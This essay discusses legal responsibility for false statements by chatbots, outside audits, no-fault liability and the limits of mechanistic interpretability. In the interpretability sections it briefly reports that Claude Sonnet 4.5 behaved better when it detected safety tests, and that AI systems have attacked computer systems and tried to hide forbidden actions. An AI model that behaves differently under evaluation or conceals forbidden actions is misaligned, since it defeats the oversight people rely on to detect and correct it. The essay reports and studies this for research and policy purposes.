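In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a problem for our usual idea of responsibility. We hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully foresee or control what it will do, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a particular result. Language models seem to fit this description well. For example, nobody at OpenAI wrote, checked or wanted the story about Holmen.

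The argument is strongest when the question is whom to blame. No engineer seems guilty of accusing Holmen of murder. But the law also has to decide who must correct a false statement and who should pay for the damage, and these decisions have never required a full explanation of the cause. An employer can be liable for harm that an employee causes at work, even though nobody can inspect the employee's thoughts. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Tests of a drug's effects can be enough to decide who may sell it and what warnings it needs.

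The argument also sets the standard of foresight too high. OpenAI could not have predicted this story about this man, but it knew, and warned users, that ChatGPT would sometimes invent facts about people. A company that knows what kind of harm its product causes can test how often that harm occurs, reduce it, and set money aside for the cases it fails to prevent.

Opacity does make causation harder to prove, but statistical evidence can sometimes take the place of a mechanism. Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a local historian forged a council record, and it does so in 10% of runs. Tests show that a precaution the developer left out would have cut this to 4%. If the precaution never causes the false statement in a run that would otherwise have avoided it, the probability that it would have prevented a given occurrence is

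(0.10 − 0.04) / 0.10 = 0.6

A court could find that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, even though nobody knows how the model came to make the accusation. If the precaution had cut the rate only to 7%, the probability that it would have prevented the harm would be 0.3, and the historian would probably lose. The developer would then escape liability in every such case, although the precaution would have prevented the harm in three out of ten.

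Such evidence also requires the developer to have kept the version of the model that made the statement, along with the instructions and documents in its context. Without these, nobody can measure how often the statement occurred or determine what would have prevented it.

### Records that make an answer checkable

For chatbots that search the web, the most practical record is a retrieval log, which saves every step from the queries to the final citations. Existing monitoring software can record all these steps if each document has a fixed identifier. A newspaper could then learn at which step the chatbot dropped its page.

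The log must be complete, however. In spring 2025, 7% of the pages that GPT-4o's search versions cited were missing from the search logs OpenAI disclosed. Either the model had read these pages and the logs were incomplete, or it had generated the addresses from its parameters, and an outsider could not tell which. Complete logs have a drawback too, since they contain people's questions, many of them private. In a dispute, a regulator or court could inspect the logs without the company publishing them, much as the Court of Justice prescribed for trade secrets.

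When a model answers from its parameters, as ChatGPT probably did in Holmen's case, a retrieval log would show only that no search took place. A searchable record of the training data would help more. If a search found a page with the wrong birth date for Schrems, OpenAI could exclude that page from future training and Schrems could ask the website to correct it. If no page gave that date, that would be good evidence that the model had generated it without a source. Neither result would prove what caused a particular answer, but Schrems would learn more from either than he did from OpenAI's first reply. The public summaries in Europe and California are far too general for this purpose.

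### Outside auditors

Companies benefit when their own records look good, so someone else has to check them. On 31 August 2026, the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online services. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to begin assessing and reducing risks from the service, including risks to fundamental rights and elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI must also submit to independent audits and provide access to data.

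An auditor with these powers could test whether ChatGPT's search favours publishers that have licensing deals with OpenAI, which outsiders have been unable to establish. But the designation applies to ChatGPT as a search engine, and its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the decision to remain open until supervision begins, presumably including how far the rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching.

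Some developers have also let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

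Evaluators inside a company could do things that outsiders cannot, such as swapping the sources of two conflicting pages across thousands of questions, examining activations in a commercial model, or checking whether a published data summary matches the corpus. However, a bank examiner acts for a regulator that can compel the bank to open its books, whereas METR has access because Anthropic granted it. The agreements also concern the safety of the models in general. They give Holmen nobody to complain to, and an evaluator's findings about average behaviour would not explain the answer he received.

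### Paying for harm without proving fault

The law can make a developer pay for harm even if nobody can show what the developer did wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for software put on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, and a defect or causal link is likely, a court can presume it. The company then has to rebut the presumption, so it bears the risk that the software's behaviour cannot be explained.

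However, the directive is poorly suited to false statements. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not damage to reputation. Holmen would have to show medically recognised psychological harm, and the version of ChatGPT he used is too old for the new rules to apply in any case. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, so it is unclear whether a false sentence can count as a defect in the software that generated it.

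Extending liability without fault to reputational harm would give people like Holmen a remedy, but it would also encourage developers to block too much. The filter that OpenAI described to Schrems would have removed every answer about him, including accurate ones. That might be reasonable for a private citizen, whom few strangers need to look up, but it would also let a politician hide from an awkward news story. A law could reduce this risk by making the company liable only if it fails to act within a set time after a complaint, though the first victim would then receive no compensation.

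This kind of liability helps the newspaper less, which wants payment for its contribution rather than damages. Nobody can measure that contribution for text in the training corpus, but developers could still pay publishers through a common fund. The fund could use retrieval logs to set shares for pages that reach the model through search, but for training data it would have to use a convention, such as an equal split.

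## Could better tools give a full explanation?

Progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal steps, will partly determine whether payments to publishers must always follow a convention such as an equal split. Researchers in the field disagree about how much it can explain, and two prominent ones have changed their minds in opposite directions. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to understand models completely. After interviewing him in 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that this vision was probably dead. Nick Cammarata, who helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI, was pessimistic for years but now thinks that networks are much easier to understand than they look.

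### The case for trying

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal to a medical scan that would let researchers find most of a finished model's faults, such as a tendency to lie. Amodei expected such scans to be possible within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He thought the work was urgent because extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable to know nothing about how it works.

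When Amodei wrote this, researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Such a scan would still fall far short of a full explanation, because it might reveal that a chatbot relies too heavily on its memory without showing why it answered "1932" in one conversation.

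In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the more demanding goal of understanding a whole network, partly because different internal processes, such as copying "1932" from a page or recalling it, can produce the same behaviour. He compares looking inside a network to using a debugger, a program that lets an engineer watch software run step by step instead of guessing from its output. He also expects understanding to remain useful when models change, whereas a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

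Gao's team trains new models with few internal connections, so that each behaviour depends on fewer parts. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which have over 1,500 channels in total (64 per head). In the new models, Gao's team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values from the training text and confirmed that the model still showed the behaviour. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

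The method cannot scale to the most capable models, and parts chosen at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Gao hopes to start with a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018, and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". Researchers could train one of these sparse models to choose between two conflicting pages and follow every step of the choice. They would then have to test whether a commercial chatbot chooses the same way.

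### Do readable parts add up to an understood model?

Researchers started using sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence for this. Some of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

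He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smallest versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced a network to pack unrelated concepts together, these versions should instead have mixed them most.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

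Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations count. Other researchers had broader objections. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thinks it doesn't significantly change the overall picture and stretches the word "readable" too far.

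The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be right, because the first is the share of neuron poles with a recognisable function and the second concerns how much researchers can explain of the model's overall workings. Labelling one neuron as responding to bridges and another as responding to the 1930s does not show how thousands of such neurons together produce "1932".

The number of neurons involved affects whether better tools could fully explain an answer. In a companion paper, Cammarata's colleagues kept only the most active neurons in one model for each token. With about 7.8% of the neurons in the parts they tested, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew.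 But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. If an answer depends on 100,000 neurons and tools can explain 97% of them, 3,000 remain unexplained, and the other 97,000 have far too many labels for anyone to read.

Readable neurons would also leave other parts of the model unexplained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata that neurons probably do not pack concepts together in this way. She expects this packing in the lists of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer. Those lists and attention carry information from a retrieved page to the answer, so they matter a great deal for questions about sources.

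Experiments could mostly settle whether understanding a model's parts is enough to understand the whole model. Researchers could use their labels for the parts to predict how the model would answer new questions about conflicting pages, then compare those predictions with its answers. Nobody has yet reported such a test of how a model selects and weights sources.

### The argument from compression

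People may be unable to understand a model completely, however good the tools become. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a text that short could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same.

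A somewhat longer explanation would still leave out unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider these cases essential because much of a model's complexity exists to handle them. A rule such as "the model follows the page that agrees with its memory" might hold for most bridges but fail for this one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from high-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. Past results give them some support. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Minder and colleagues have found one high-level pattern, a direction that moves a model between relying on documents and relying on memory.

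The argument from compression is convincing for a whole model but weaker for a single answer. A model presumably needs much of its size to store facts, such as the opening dates of bridges, and no short text could list them all. But the procedure for choosing between two pages could be short, just as the instructions for using a telephone directory are much shorter than the directory. The main steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to get from Dallas to Austin can be described in two sentences, and experiments supported that description, though it covers only part of the computation.

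A reply to Gao's essay argues that to be certain why a model gave one answer, someone would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes the explanation wrong, which again requires knowledge of the whole network. It adds that people probably could not get close to certainty with less, partly because some components take over when researchers switch others off. But few people who ask about a bridge need certainty. An engineer who wants to correct the date can accept an explanation that predicts the effect of the correction, even if it might fail in other cases.

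### Why two teams changed their goals

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new focus on practical problems in AI safety, with regular tests of whether a method helps.

One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately it could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. Looking back, Nanda, Engels and colleagues could not say what a better score meant, because perfect accuracy was unrealistic and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this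 was mostly false.

They cite a case from Anthropic as a model for the new approach. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this detection, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple adjustment had worked better than more complex methods. A comparable task for sources would be to predict whether swapping the names on two pages would change an answer. A tool could do that well and still leave most of the model unexplained.

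The team does not rule out achieving the more ambitious goal with time and investment, and does not want everyone to abandon it. But Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want.

Critics of the new approach worry that it will prevent important discoveries. One reply to the team's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that once researchers judge methods by their scores on practical tasks, methods that score well will survive whether or not they produce understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as a tool that fails by both standards, because they can invent details and nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that led to it.

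Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how these interact. It now prioritises research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of detail.

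Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need other ways to monitor them. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident.

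Neither announcement shows that complete understanding is impossible. DeepMind's is stronger evidence that it is difficult, because it reports failed predictions. Anthropic's new priorities are closer to Amodei's scan than to Gao's full understanding, so they do not clearly contradict his promise. They could help with questions about sources, since people investigating misbehaviour often try to find which parts of the context drove a model's decision. But an investigation that takes a team of specialists is practical for a serious incident and impractical for every minor error, such as a wrong date.

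### How accurate must an explanation be?

An explanation can look nearly complete by one measure and very incomplete by another. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (July 2024) criticised how researchers reported the accuracy of sparse autoencoders. When they replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's version, the increase in prediction error often looked small, but Bushnaq estimated that the model became as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

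An invented example shows how both can be true. Prediction error falls slowly as developers use more computation C, and it has a floor that no amount of computation can remove. Suppose that

error = 1.70 + k / C^0.15

and that the original model has an error of 2.00, so the avoidable part is 0.30. Inserting the autoencoder raises the error to 2.15, an increase of only 7.5%. But the avoidable part has grown from 0.30 to 0.45, or by a factor of 1.5. To find how much less computation would produce the same error, solve

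(C original / C equivalent)^0.15 = 1.5, so C original / C equivalent = 1.5^(1/0.15) ≈ 15

The model with the autoencoder predicts text only as well as one trained with a fifteenth of the computation. By the same formula, the 2.9% rise that Cammarata's colleagues reported would equal losing about two-thirds of the computation. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed curve. Nanda accepted Bushnaq's general point but replied that the right curve is usually hard to find.

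Gao wants much stricter tests. In one, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of.

How much error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for, which no experiment can decide. Once someone has chosen a purpose, experiments can test whether the explanation is accurate enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a chatbot generally prefers newspapers can tolerate many small errors. If the engineer wants to know why the chatbot gave a particular date, even a small average error may be too much, because the explanation could omit the part of the model that stored or copied the year.

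### Would automated researchers change the cost?

Much interpretability work is slow because people have to do it by hand. Amodei noted that researchers had manually found only a small number of circuits, and expected they would need to automate the search for the millions that remain. AI systems already label features, and Cammarata wants them to run experiments on neurons and circuits in very large numbers. One supporter of Gao's goal argues that research that seems very limited today could still succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour.

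Automation could make it affordable to investigate why a model gave a single wrong date, which would help more with ordinary complaints than a complete theory of the model. How much automation lowers the cost has to be measured, and the answer could change quickly as AI improves.

Even if an analysis takes few resources, people may not understand the result. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a similar concern in physics. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, although he thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break these solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, by having them solve puzzles based on those concepts. Their results improved and their comments suggested some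 explicit understanding, but it was hard to tell how complete that understanding was.

People may not need to follow the whole analysis to check an explanation of how a chatbot used its sources. Suppose an automated researcher reports that the chatbot copied "1932" from the encyclopaedia because that year matched its memory. The researcher predicts that the chatbot would copy "1931" from the newspaper if someone changed the stored memory to 1931. An engineer could test this prediction without having found the mechanism. A wrong explanation might pass one such test by luck but would be less likely to pass several different ones.

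### Disagreements that better tools cannot settle

Some disputes about explanation are conceptual. Researchers have no agreed way to determine where one of a model's circuits ends and another begins. The blogger CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, came to see this as the central problem rather than a technical detail. Two teams could measure every activation behind "1932", agree on the numbers and still divide the computation into different circuits. Experiments can show which division makes better predictions, but if both predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

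The dispute over how to divide credit among ten pages that all give 1932 is also conceptual. Better tools might show exactly how each page changed the parameters, and cheaper retraining could show what the chatbot would have answered if any combination of the pages had been left out. The publishers could accept all these results and still disagree about who deserves the credit.
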